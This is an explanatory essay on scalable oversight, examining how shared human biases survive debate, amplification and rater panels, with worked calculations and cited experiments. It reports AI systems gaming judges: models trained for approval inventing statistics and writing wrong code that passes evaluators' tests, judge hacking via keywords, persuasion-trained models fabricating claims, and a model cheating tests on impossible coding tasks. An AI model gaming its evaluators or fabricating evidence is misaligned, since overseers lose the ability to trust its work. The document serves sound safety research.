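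Christiano also concedes that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like. He doesn't see this as a strong objection, because he expects people to eventually converge on good enough answers. If he is right, redundancy and division of labour could correct errors that people would recognise with more time, but not a bias that would survive unlimited reflection.

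## The view that shared bias passes through every method

Sceptics think the problem extends beyond biases that would survive unlimited reflection. They argue that any method built from human answers will also pass on ordinary biases, such as expecting projects to finish on time, unless its designers find a way around them. Geoffrey Irving, who helped invent debate, makes this argument, but he thinks better methods may get past some of these biases.

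### A shortcut through a very large computation

Charlie Steiner raised the problem in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's 2025 post announcing prover-estimator debate, asking what would happen if people always rated positive-sounding claims as probable and negative-sounding ones as improbable. Alice, the prover, could exploit this bias because she writes the sub-claims and chooses which one to dispute.

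Suppose Alice includes two statements about an operation: that nine in ten patients survive it, and that one in ten dies. They mean the same thing, but people give the survival statement a probability of 80% and the death statement 30%. If Bob, the estimator, says 80% for both, Alice disputes his figure for the death statement, and the human judge agrees with her. If he instead predicts what people will say and answers 80% and 30%, she points out that his estimates are inconsistent. Steiner thought Bob had no defence against either objection.

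Irving replied that debate and amplification are ways to speed up a very large computation. If each claim splits into ten sub-claims, and this continues for six levels, there are a million leaf questions. In principle, people could answer all of them and combine the answers from the bottom up. A debate reaches only one leaf question, and the hope is that it gives the same result as the full computation.

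Irving therefore divides safety into two questions: whether the full computation and every slightly altered version of it would be safe, and whether training AI systems through debate would produce one of those versions. The research on obfuscated arguments addresses the second question. Systematic bias can make the full computation itself unsafe, and debate would then lead to a wrong answer even if it reproduced that computation perfectly. In Steiner's example, Alice's wording would still decide many of the answers even if people answered all million leaf questions.

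Irving gives the example of safety research, which many organisations plan to automate using scalable oversight. People "love to be optimistic that new safety schemes might work", and if the judges in a debate about such a scheme share that optimism, the debate could reproduce it faithfully.

### What a procedure can learn by asking people

In a post for UK AISI, Irving sets this out formally. He treats the human as an *oracle*, meaning a source of answers that a procedure can consult but not look inside:

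H: X → ΔY

Here X is the set of possible questions, Y is the set of possible answers, and ΔY is the set of probability distributions over Y. H gives a distribution because a person may answer the same question differently at different times.

A procedure, M, can only send questions to a human, H, and receive answers. M includes choices such as whether to use counterarguments, when to consult H and how to train the judges. M(H) is the result of running M with a particular H. M has too many steps to run in full, so developers use something like debate to skip most of them. They still need M(H) to be safe despite all of H's errors.

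M can deal with noise by repeating a question but, as with voting, this works only if H is right more often than wrong. M can't tell from the answers whether H is. If M asks a yes-or-no question 101 times, 61 yeses and 40 noes could mean that the truth is "yes" and H is fairly reliable, or that the truth is "no" and H leans towards "yes".

The same difficulty applies to any procedure, however elaborate, because M's output depends only on the answers it receives. If people would answer all of M's questions the same way whether the truth was "yes" or "no", M would give the same output in both cases and be wrong in one of them. To overcome a bias, M has to include a question whose answer changes with the truth.

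For example, people asked how long a new tram line will take might say four years whether the real figure is four or seven. If M instead asks them to look up how long the last ten lines took, they may report an average of seven. M then has two conflicting answers and needs a reason to prefer the records. It could ask H which to trust, but people who believe their own project is different will choose the forecast. A designer could tell M to favour records, but would first have to know about the bias.

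Irving calls this "a lot to ask of M". He thinks developers are more likely to have a procedure that would be safe if people made no errors, or only random ones, but isn't safe with real people. (He goes on to propose a form of debate that tolerates a small share of errors in unknown places.)

Replacing the human with a panel of AI judges leads to the same problem. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites a result by Afrin and Shihab that averaging the scores of several AI judges preserves their common error, and that no one can tell from the scores how large it is. Suppose five judges give a report 8, 8, 7, 9 and 8 out of 10. The report may deserve an 8, or it may deserve a 6 and the judges may all be about two points too generous.

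### What training for approval leaves behind

Training can also make the effects of a shared bias worse by changing which errors an AI system makes. Bowkis and colleagues, including Irving, make this argument about AI agents that carry out alignment research and help assess whether the next model is safe. They assume the agents aren't trying to sabotage the work, but still expect training on approval to leave mostly errors that reviewers don't notice.

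A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a model makes 100 errors in a batch of work, 50 obvious and 50 subtle. Reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones, and each round of training removes the errors they catch.

| Stage | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | Errors reviewers catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50 | 50 | 50 of 100 |
| After one round | 5 | 45 | 9 of 50 |
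| After two rounds | 0.5 | 40.5 | 4.5 of 41 |

After two rounds, reviewers find 91% fewer errors than at the start, but the model makes only 59% fewer. The share of the model's errors that they catch has fallen from half to about a ninth. This is a best case for training because it assumes that no new errors appear. A model might also win approval by adding subtle errors, such as overstating what a result shows.

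With several reviewers, training would favour exactly the errors that match their shared biases.

Wen and colleagues found that more wrong answers were accepted after training, which fits this argument, although haste may explain part of the rise. For AI-run research, the argument is still mostly a prediction. Bowkis and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time on impossible coding tasks, but they say many such errors are relatively easy to catch at present. They expect errors to become harder to catch as tasks become harder to verify.

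They give further reasons why reviewers may struggle. AI agents can make mistakes that a human researcher probably wouldn't, such as giving a test file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Agents can also produce so much research that people have to review it in a hurry.

Human researchers share blind spots too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the luminiferous aether, a substance supposed to carry light waves, despite a lack of evidence for it. Asking more physicists would not have corrected the mistake. They gave up the idea only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 undermined it. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research can't rely on this kind of correction, because an overly optimistic safety assessment could lead a developer to deploy a dangerous system before anyone discovers the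 error.

### Predictable errors and random labels

Eliezer Yudkowsky had made a more general argument four years earlier in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal. He wrote that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". The best prediction of their ratings therefore includes their errors, so a system that learns to predict the ratings will also give high scores to cases that people wrongly rate highly.

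Suppose that when raters compare a correct answer with a longer wrong one, they choose the wrong one 60% of the time. A reward model that rewards only correctness will predict their choices on these pairs 40% of the time. One that also rewards length enough will predict them 60% of the time, so training pushes the model towards rewarding length, and collecting more ratings only reinforces this. According to *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, reward models often put more weight on length or agreement with the user than on factual correctness, and unreliable human feedback is a major reason.

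One reply is that neural networks can learn well from very bad labels. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, trained networks to recognise handwritten digits after adding 100 randomly labelled images for every correctly labelled one. Their best network got 91% of the digits right. They found similar results on two sets of photographs with less extreme noise. If networks can learn from labels this noisy, biased ratings might reduce accuracy only slightly.

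The digit result is possible because the random labels are spread evenly over the ten digits. With 100 random labels for each correct one, about 11 of every 101 labels for a given digit are correct and each wrong digit gets about 10, so the correct label is still the most common. Learning from such a small lead takes more data. At 10 random labels for each correct one, a network needed 2,000 correct labels to reach 90% accuracy, and at 50 to one it needed 10,000.

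Rolnick and colleagues also tested uneven noise, in which some wrong digits were more common than others. The networks performed about as well as before until the most common wrong label was nearly as likely as the correct one. The experiment stopped when the two were equally likely. If the wrong label were more common than the correct one, a network that learned the labels well would learn the wrong answer, and more data would increase its confidence in that answer.

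A low overall error rate offers little protection if the errors follow a pattern. In the experiment, the wrong labels could depend on which digit an image showed but not on how that image looked. Human errors often depend on such details. Suppose one in ten sevens has a bar through it, and raters who don't know this style label 80% of the barred sevens as fours. Only 8% of all sevens then have the wrong label, compared with about 89% of the digits in the noisiest experiment. But a network can detect the bar, so it would learn to label barred sevens as fours. Rolnick and colleagues also assumed that nobody chose the errors to do damage, whereas training gives a debater an incentive to seek out the judge's mistakes.

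The reply therefore works against noise but not against systematic error. Yudkowsky concludes that a system would kill its operators if it perfectly learned and perfectly maximised the rewards they assign. A better objection is that actual training does neither. Developers usually start with a model trained on vast amounts of human text and limit how far feedback can change it. A bias in the ratings might then make the model flattering or long-winded without making it lethal. Yudkowsky's argument gives good reason to expect models to learn their raters' biases, but how much harm follows depends on how strongly developers optimise for high ratings and what the model can do.

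### Biases that people can locate

Sceptics accept that some biases can be fixed. In the UK AISI post, Irving sets aside errors whose location is known and hopes developers can handle them by other means. In *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks* (2018), Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues used a small set of trusted labels to make classifiers more robust to severe errors in the rest. With the barred sevens, a few hundred correctly labelled examples would show developers what raters were getting wrong, and the developers could adjust for it.

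This is harder for the questions scalable oversight is meant to answer, because often nobody has trusted labels for them. If the people supplying the trusted labels share the raters' bias, comparing their labels with the raters' labels won't reveal it.

However, some biases can be found without knowing the right answer. The résumé experiment revealed one by changing only the applicants' names, and hiding the names is a simple remedy. Asking people about both survival and death would expose the bias in Steiner's example. Comparisons like these could miss the habit of underestimating how long a job will take, so someone would have to check estimates against how long the jobs took.

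Developers can also try to improve human judgement directly. AISI asks whether it would help to weight ratings by the rater's confidence, pool several people's ratings, let raters discuss their choices or give them more time. Confidence weighting would make ratings worse on questions where the raters who are wrong are the most confident. Bowkis and colleagues suggest selecting and training judges carefully and designing tools that point reviewers to the most important decisions. They think these measures are worthwhile but unlikely to be enough.

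Bowkis and colleagues also accept that decomposition can help if people can judge each part more accurately than the whole, even when some parts still require difficult judgements. They leave open how often that is true in alignment research. Existing methods rely on one person being able to give a clear and correct answer to each sub-question, which isn't always possible. For example, experts may disagree about how relevant an experiment on a specially built test model is to whether the next AI system is secretly pursuing its own goals, and a wrong answer could undermine the whole safety assessment. Bowkis and colleagues add that current methods have no good way to combine parts whose errors are correlated.

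## Errors in proposing answers and errors in judging them

The harm a bias does depends on the job of the person who has it. Suppose a city's planners like trams and rarely think of buses, although express buses would serve the city best. If the planners only draw up proposals, someone else can suggest buses, but if they choose between the proposals, they may reject buses no matter how many people suggest them.

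### The same bias in two roles

Considering more designs helps with errors in proposing. If each attempt has a 10% chance of producing the best design, 20 independent attempts will include it 88% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰). But a planner with a complete blind spot for buses won't propose them even in a thousand attempts. A single proposal from someone without the blind spot is enough to put buses on the list.

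When the error is in judging, considering more designs makes a flawed one more likely to win. Suppose 1% of designs have an impossibly short construction schedule, and the judge likes short schedules so much that they prefer any such design to a realistic one. With one candidate, a flawed design wins 1% of the time. With 100 candidates, a flawed design wins whenever at least one is present, which happens 63% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). With 1,000, a flawed design almost always wins.

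Both errors can occur in the same search. In the table below, each design has a 10% chance of being the best, a 1% chance of being flawed but attractive, and an 89% chance of being ordinary.

| Designs considered | Best design is among them | Flawed design wins | Best design wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 10% |
| 20 | 88% | 18% | 72% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 63% | 37% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | under 0.01% |

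The judge does best when choosing among about 23 designs, and after that more search does more harm than good. A better judge allows a longer search but only delays the problem. If one design in 1,000 fooled the judge instead of one in 100, it would take 1,000 designs instead of 100 for a flawed one to win 63% of the time.

Training a model on ratings is a search of this kind, because the model tries many responses and shifts towards those that score well. The three views differ in what they expect from this search. Supporters of redundancy can point to the first calculation, in which some independent proposers find answers that others miss. Sceptics worry about the second calculation. The inventors of debate accept that judges have weaknesses, but hope that an opponent will search for the flaw in an answer as hard as the proposer searches for an answer that wins.

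### How people come up with options

Psychologists use the term *act generation* for proposing actions that might solve a problem. Charles Gettys and his colleagues at the University of Oklahoma studied it for years and repeatedly found that people miss options worth considering (e.g. Gettys, Pliske and colleagues, 1987, *An evaluation of human act generation performance*).

One of their experiments, reported in *Ability and Expertise in Act Generation* (Engelmann and Gettys, 1983), shows how much each person misses. The researchers asked 12 psychology graduate students how their department could keep attracting talented students. The participants had unlimited time, and when they said they had run out of ideas, the experimenter asked them to continue. They then had at least a week to write down any further ideas.

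Each student produced 26 different ideas on average, about 14% of the group's 180. The extra week added only 8% to the number of ideas from the first session, so asking other people helped far more than giving the same person longer.

The students did less badly on quality. Ten of the 12 thought of giving students more money, the idea the group later rated highest, and everyone had several good ideas. However, the students did the rating themselves, and the researchers could only measure each person against the group's combined list, so an excellent idea that none of the 12 had would not have counted as missing.

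Paying people more doesn't seem to help them generate ideas. Engelmann and Gettys cite an earlier experiment in which substantial cash incentives improved neither the number nor the quality of ideas. The effect of expertise is less clear. The graduate students produced about twice as many ideas as undergraduates had in earlier studies of a different problem. But they also outperformed undergraduates on a problem outside their field, which suggests that general ability explained much of the difference.

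Experts did worse in research on *hypothesis generation*, in which people list possible explanations for something they observe. Car mechanics and curriculum advisers gave lists nearly as incomplete as those of people without their training.

In a recent preprint, Morris and colleagues propose that people use different mental processes to generate options and to choose between them. People quickly call up actions that have usually worked well, then think more carefully about which of these suits the present case. This saves a great deal of effort, but the best option may never come to mind if it rarely works in other situations.

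Zhang, Oikarinen and Cushman (2025) describe a similar process, in which people who have learned to expect little from an action may never think of it, even when it is the only one that solves the problem. Recent examples can also narrow the search. Designers who have just seen one solution tend to copy its features, including its faults. Psychologists call this *design fixation*.

Blind spots like these are close to the 0% case in the calculation, so asking the same person again helps little. Someone with different experience might find the missing option at once, and an AI system might also find it. In plain rating and debate, AI systems already propose the answers, so people's blind spots matter more in decomposition and amplification, where a person has to think of the sub-questions.

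### Demonstrations and ratings

When developers train a model, they can have people write demonstrations, which are good answers for the model to imitate, or rate answers that the model has written.

A model that imitates demonstrations makes its demonstrators' mistakes about as often as they do. If 1% of the transit plans it learns from have impossible schedules, about 1% of its own plans will too. It will also rarely propose express buses if the demonstrators rarely did. Training on ratings removes this limit, because a rater can reward a bus network they would never have designed. But if raters prefer short schedules, this training can push the share of plans with impossible schedules from 1% towards 100%.

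Wen and colleagues first trained the two models in their experiment by imitation, one on example answers with supporting arguments and the other on correct programs. They then trained both for approval. They had noticed that evaluators of programs relied on a few simple tests, so they rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests available. This reward correlated with an evaluator's verdict at 0.59, almost as strongly as another evaluator's verdict did, at 0.63.

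The models made many errors both before and after training for approval, but the earlier errors were easier to spot. The imitating model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other, or invented evidence irrelevant to the question. After training for approval, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more convincing. In one case it made up statistics about the economic benefits of free access to research, and an evaluator cited them as the reason for agreeing.

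Programming showed the same pattern. The imitating model's wrong programs usually failed the first test an evaluator wrote, while the later model's could pass all three to five of the evaluator's tests, even though training had not used those tests. The later model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with more tangled logic and fewer separate functions, so evaluators had to rely more on testing.

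The evaluators spent slightly longer on the later programs, 558 seconds on average compared with 540, so they were not trying less hard. Most of them made more errors after the training, between 71% and 90% depending on the set-up, so the increase was not due to a few gullible people.

Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding correctness. These models became more accurate, and they misled evaluators far less often when they were wrong. The harm therefore came from rewarding approval, not from reinforcement learning itself.

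### Search against AI judges

Since 2024, researchers have studied the same problem mostly with AI judges, which are cheap enough to consult thousands of times. An experiment in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) closely resembles the calculation about flawed designs. A small language model wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems. Then, without running the programs, the same model picked the one it judged most likely to be correct for each problem.

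When the judge saw one program per problem, it approved about 47% of them, and 27% worked. When it could choose from 16, it approved about 88% of its choices, but only 29% worked.

Zhou also trained a model on school mathematics, using the model's own verdicts as the reward. Approval rose from 72% to 94%, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 20%. A larger model that had played no part in the training accepted 57% of the wrong answers before the training and 77% afterwards, so the new errors could get past more than one judge. Approval did not become inflated when the reward was correctness instead.

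Accuracy was this low because the researcher had stopped the model from reasoning before it answered. That choice matters, because the harm a judge can do depends on how often the model is wrong. Let *a* be the share of answers that are correct, *f* the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and *m* the share of correct answers that it rejects. The judge approves *a*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *a*)*f* of all answers, so approval exceeds accuracy by

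(1 − *a*)*f* − *am*.

The gap can't be more than 1 − *a*, the share of wrong answers. With 20% of answers correct, it could reach 80 percentage points, and it reached 74. When the model could reason, it got 84% right before training, which limited the gap to 16 points, and the actual gap was 9. A flawed judge does little damage on tasks a model nearly always gets right, but people don't need scalable oversight for those.

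Better judges reduce the damage from judge hacking, in which a model learns to get wrong answers accepted. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small models on school mathematics against judges of different sizes. With a one-billion-parameter judge, acceptance of the smaller model's answers rose from 62% to 100%, while its accuracy fell from 33% to 2%. With a seven-billion-parameter judge, acceptance rose only from 47% to 58%, and accuracy stayed at 33%.

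Even the stronger judge accepted more wrong answers as training went on. It accepted 16% of the smaller model's wrong answers at the start and 47% late in training. It also accepted an answer from the larger model in which every step was correct except the last, which added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41.

A person would probably have caught that mistake. These judges are also tiny by 2026 standards, and training against them doesn't always cause inflation. When Zhou repeated the experiment with a model from another developer, two of the five training runs showed none. The results support the idea that search finds a judge's weak points, but they can't show how many such points people have.

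A judge can also be hard to persuade without being good at judging. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), models earned rewards only for changing a listener's beliefs. In a test based on material from the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, models facing a stubborn listener went from about one fabricated claim per game to more than six after 100 training steps. They used false information in 73% of cases after training with a neutral listener and in nearly all cases after training with a stubborn one. Stubbornness made honest arguments less effective, and the listener evidently didn't penalise lies enough to discourage them.

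Developers may mistake this kind of change for progress. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automatic process for improving an AI agent. Without any hint, the process found that the agent's judge responded to certain keywords. Copying them raised the agent's score from 23.1% to 80.0%, and developers could not have told from the score alone that the improvement was false.

### Critics that help the judge

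If search can find flaws that appeal to a judge, developers can also use it to expose those flaws. An AI critic reads another system's answer and proposes objections, and the human judge still decides whether they are valid. If a single critic has a 10% chance of finding a flaw, at least one of 20 independent critics will find it 88% of the time, but this helps only if the judge recognises that the objection is right.

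In 2022, Saunders and colleagues tested AI-written critiques on subtle, misleading errors. Wen and colleagues point out that most later research on assistance did not test such errors. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues built a critic called CriticGPT. According to Jain, Bridgers and colleagues in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than it did alone. McAleese and colleagues also described a trade-off in which critics that report more real flaws invent more false ones.

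Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied what kind of help lets people contribute judgment of their own. Their raters checked whether sentences written by the company's Gemini models were accurate. An AI fact-checker was right more often than the raters overall, but on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, the raters' majority verdict was right 71.3% of the time and the AI's 60.5%. The researchers then gave different groups different parts of the AI's work on these sentences.

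Search results with selected quotations helped raters. When the AI's verdict was correct, raters who saw only this evidence were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for unaided raters. When the AI's verdict was wrong, they did no worse than unaided raters. Also showing raters the AI's reasoning and verdict raised their accuracy to 86% when the AI was right, but made them significantly less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong, so there was no reliable gain overall.

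The difference makes sense because evidence gives the judge more to consider, whereas a judge who sees a verdict may stop judging. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a rater given an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI. The benefit of evidence may not last. When Jain and colleagues tested raters who had become more practised, the evidence no longer improved their accuracy.

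A larger study a year later, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), was less encouraging. It collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, including whether an AI system was lying and whether its plan was dangerous. Without help, groups of three raters were right 62.5% of the time and the AI model 65.3%. The groups and the model often erred on different items, so someone who always knew which to believe would have been right 78% of the time.

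One form of help showed raters up to three possible answers from the model, each with a short justification, in random order. This barely changed overall accuracy, but on the items that the model got wrong, the raters' accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. They had become less useful exactly where the model needed correcting. (The researchers caution that they were comparing groups and did not establish that the help caused the difference.)

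Critics can miss flaws as well. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, AI critics wrongly endorsed between 7% and 20% of the answers they examined. When the AI judges erred, they also mostly approved wrong answers. In training, this is more damaging than rejecting correct answers because it rewards the error.

Scientific peer review gives some idea of how well critics do on difficult, open-ended work. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from Nature-family journals, and some said that the AI had found important problems that every human reviewer had missed. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) reports that the AI model GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% overall, and the top-rated human review 48.2%, on a measure that combined correctness, importance and supporting evidence. But the AI's individual criticisms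 were less often correct, so someone has to sort the real problems from the false ones.

That sorting is also a judging task, so it can fail in the same way. If developers reward critics for convincing the judge, training will favor objections that sound damaging, whether or not they are true. A second critic can attack the first one's objections, but that is a form of debate, which relies on a judge who can tell when a reply succeeds.

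### Choosing the questions

Some errors affect both proposing and judging. In decomposition, the person who picks the sub-questions is proposing, but their list also determines how everyone judges the answers. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), who study how people set objectives, observe that a decision-maker who overlooks a key objective may ignore information that would distinguish between the options.

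Suppose a team compares transit designs on cost and ridership but forgets about disruption. One design in 20 saves money by closing the main shopping streets for three years, so it wins on the team's criteria. If the team considers a single design, it has a 5% chance of choosing one of these. If it searches through 100, the chance is over 99%. The omission began as a failure to think of something, but once it shaped the criteria, more search made a bad choice more likely.

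Gettys (1983), in *Research and Theory on Predecision Processes*, pointed out that a decision can be the best one within someone's model of a problem and still be bad in reality because the model left something out. He suggested that decision theorists might have their priorities backwards, since they put great effort into choosing well between options and little into finding out whether people can set up the problem properly.

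The remedy for proposing errors also works here if it comes early enough. One resident can correct the criteria by asking about the shopping streets before the search begins. After the search, the team has a winning design that looks excellent by every measure it uses, so it has no obvious reason to add another measure.

When an AI system chooses the questions, the system can omit one that matters, as a person can. Shi and colleagues tested a second form of help in which a model split each task into subtasks, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the rater. On questions about different cultures, the model filled in 96% of the subtasks, and in 86.5% of sessions it left none for the rater. Raters mostly reviewed the model's answers to subtasks that the model had chosen. Across all the tasks, their accuracy on items that the model got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%,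 although overall accuracy rose by two points.

Choosing the evidence raises the same difficulty. Bowkis and colleagues consider having an AI agent pick a few key papers so that people don't have to weigh a large body of safety research. They point out that this simplifies the final judgement but requires people to trust the agent's view of which papers matter. Debate offers some protection, because an opponent can object to a misleading framing.

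### Where checking is no easier than producing

All of these methods depend on answers being easier to judge than to propose. "AI Safety via Debate" starts from this idea, and it clearly holds for some tasks. Finding the factors of 899 takes some effort, but the judge in the debate about prime numbers could confirm them with one multiplication. That multiplication also settles the question, so a clever argument can't make a wrong pair pass.

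Programs are different because an error can be anywhere. A judge can prove a program wrong with one input on which it fails, but to approve it they have to rule out every such input. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, the full test sets averaged 34 tests per problem, far more than the evaluators wrote. If a fault shows up on one input in 20, two random tests will miss it 90% of the time and 34 will miss it 17% of the time.

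Critics and debate are well suited to this kind of task because the judge can easily confirm a failing input once someone else finds it, even though the judge could not have found it alone. The opponent may still struggle to find it, as the work on obfuscated arguments showed.

How easy it is to check answers also depends on where they come from. Evaluators misjudged 31.3% of the imitating model's programs and 45.7% of its programs after it was trained for approval, on the same kind of problem. People may be good at checking ordinary answers but poor at checking answers selected for passing the check. Experiments that test judges only on ordinary answers will therefore make checking look easier than it is during training.

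On some tasks, people usually fail to recognise the right answer even when they see it. Shi and colleagues looked at cases where the model's top answer was wrong but another answer on its list was correct. Raters who picked an answer from the list chose the correct one only 11% of the time on questions about whether an AI system was lying, and 16% of the time on questions about alignment and values.

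The lists had at most three answers, so picking at random would have been right at least a third of the time. Random error can't explain a result so far below that. The raters must have been drawn to the same wrong answers as the model, even though they didn't know which answer it preferred. People might do better on questions that hadn't already misled the model, but human judgment is most needed on the ones that had. Proposing more answers would not have helped, because the right one was already on the list.

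Checking an answer can also require the ability to solve the problem. In Zhou's experiments, AI judges that had to write their own solution before seeing the candidate's became much harder to fool, but only if they could solve the problems. The smallest judge's own programs were mostly wrong, and this procedure made its verdicts slightly worse. A judge who has to solve a problem to check the answer gains little from checking supposedly being easier than solving, and scalable oversight is meant for questions that the judge can't answer alone.

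The hardest tasks have no clear standard to check against. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks, where experts reliably agree on what is correct, from fuzzy ones, where they may not. People do some fuzzy tasks well, such as judging whether a photograph contains a bus or a piece of writing is good. They are much less reliable at judging what a set of experiments implies about how a more advanced AI system will behave.

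Reviewers can't safely wait for events to correct this kind of mistake, so they have to judge how far the experiments generalise. The researcher had to make the same judgement when writing the conclusion.

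## When people's errors are independent and when they are shared

Asking several reviewers to judge a hard set of experiments helps only if they go wrong for different reasons. Supporters of redundancy expect enough errors to differ from person to person, while sceptics expect nearly everyone to share the errors that matter most. Which view is right depends on the kind of error.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

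The Marquis de Condorcet published the mathematical case for voting in 1785. Suppose an odd number of people vote independently on a question with two possible answers, and each person has the same probability of being right. If that probability is above one half, the majority's chance of being right rises toward 100% as the group grows. If it is below one half, a larger group is more likely to be wrong.

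| Number of voters | Majority is right, if each voter is right 60% of the time | Majority is right, if each voter is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

As with the three-agent vote, this result fails when some questions mislead most voters. Suppose 101 people are each right 80% of the time on two-thirds of the questions, and 20% of the time on the remaining third, which are misleading. Each person is still right 60% of the time overall. But the majority gets nearly all the ordinary questions right and nearly all the misleading ones wrong, so it is right 67% of the time, not 98%. The voters' errors coincide because the same questions mislead them, even though they never influenced one another.

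### How much an extra judge adds

The same thing happens when people estimate a quantity and someone averages the estimates. Let σ² be the variance of one person's estimate and ρ the correlation between any two people's errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they always move together. The variance of a sum is the sum of the individual variances plus a covariance for each ordered pair of people. With *n* people, that makes *n* variances of σ² and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing the total by *n*² gives the variance of the average:

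σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*)

Adding people shrinks the (1 − ρ)/*n* term but leaves the ρ term unchanged. In the earlier example of a 100-day job, averaging 25 independent estimates cut the variance from 400 to 16. With a correlation of 0.3, averaging 25 estimates would cut it only to 131, and no number of estimates could bring it below 120.

We can also ask how many independent judges would do as well as *n* correlated ones. Setting the expression above equal to the variance for independent judges gives the effective number:

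*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

Ten judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 are worth 2.7 independent judges, and a hundred are worth 3.26. The limit is 1 divided by the correlation, or about 3.3, however many judges are added. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, called such upper limits "remarkably low". Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, were also surprised by how little another correlated expert usually adds.

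The 101 voters in the example have a correlation of one third, so they are worth just under three independent voters. Three independent voters who are each right 60% of the time reach the right answer 65% of the time, close to the 67% for the whole crowd.

Even the effective number of independent judges can overstate a panel's accuracy, because correlation measures only how errors vary together. If everyone underestimates every job by 30 days, that constant error does not affect the correlation ρ.

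### A crowd with a shared intuition

*Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale* describes an experiment that collected over 500,000 responses to 1,000 questions in 50 subject areas. Overall, the crowd's answer was better than its average member's, but its advantage varied a great deal between questions.

*Intuitive Biases in Choice Versus Estimation* (Simmons, Nelson and colleagues, 2011) studied a kind of question that crowds answer badly. Over a whole season, the researchers had American football fans bet more than $20,000 in total on professional games against a point spread, which is the number of points by which the stronger team has to win for a bet on it to pay. The researchers had raised the spreads so that the weaker team was the better bet. For example, if a team was likely to win by about six points, the spread might be nine.

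Researchers had raised the spreads, so the crowd should have backed the weaker teams. According to the University of Chicago's announcement, *Does the wisdom of crowds prevail when betting on football?* (2010), the crowd chose the favourites 89% of the time. It still chose them 83% of the time when the researchers warned fans about the raised spreads. The bias grew over the season, even though fans could see earlier results. Simmons and colleagues suggest that fans explained their wins and losses in ways that rewarded betting on intuition.

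The bias disappeared when fans estimated how many points a team would win by instead of choosing a side against the spread. The new question drew on the same knowledge but made people less likely to answer "Which team is better?" instead, so the researchers removed the bias without finding better judges or adding more.

This fits Irving's argument that a procedure can overcome a bias only if it includes a question whose answer changes with the truth. But the researchers knew which wording worked better only because they could compare both sets of predictions with the game results.

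### When judges see one another's answers

People's errors may start out different but not stay that way. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions about geography and crime. In groups of twelve, the students answered each question five times. Between rounds, some saw their group's average answer, some saw everyone's answers, and others saw neither.

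Students who learned other people's answers gave more similar answers themselves, but the group didn't become more accurate. The correct answer was also more likely to lie near the edge of the group's range, so the range would have misled an outsider who used it as a guide. The students nevertheless became more confident. If developers let raters see one another's scores, high agreement may show only that the raters copied each other.

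Discussion can help if the groups stay separate. *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment with 5,180 people at a live event in Buenos Aires. Working alone, people first answered general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. They then talked in groups of five and agreed on an answer. The average of four groups' answers (20 people in all) was more accurate than the average of the thousands of individual answers.

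The two experiments are compatible, because members of a small group can exchange reasons as well as numbers and can talk someone out of a wild guess. A mistake in one group also can't spread to the others. For oversight, this suggests having raters discuss a case in several small groups and pooling the groups' verdicts. The small-group result is weaker evidence about shared bias, because guesses about the height of a tower vary widely, and much of the gain could come from reducing that variation.

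### Giving more weight to confident judges

AISI cites an experiment from *Optimally Interacting Minds* (Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues, 2010) for its proposal to weight ratings by confidence. Pairs of people watched two brief displays and each decided which one contained a patch with slightly higher contrast. If they disagreed, they talked and settled on a joint answer. Pairs with similar eyesight did better together than their better member did alone, but pairs with very different eyesight did worse than their better member.

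Bahrami and colleagues explain this with a model in which each person communicates how confident they are. If the two have sensitivities *s*₁ and *s*₂, the pair has a sensitivity of

(*s*₁ + *s*₂)/√2

Two equally sensitive observers are therefore 41% more sensitive together than either alone. If one is half as sensitive as the other, the pair is only 6% more sensitive than its better member, and if one is a fifth as sensitive, the pair is 15% less sensitive. Talking helps only if the weaker member is at least 41% as sensitive as the stronger one.

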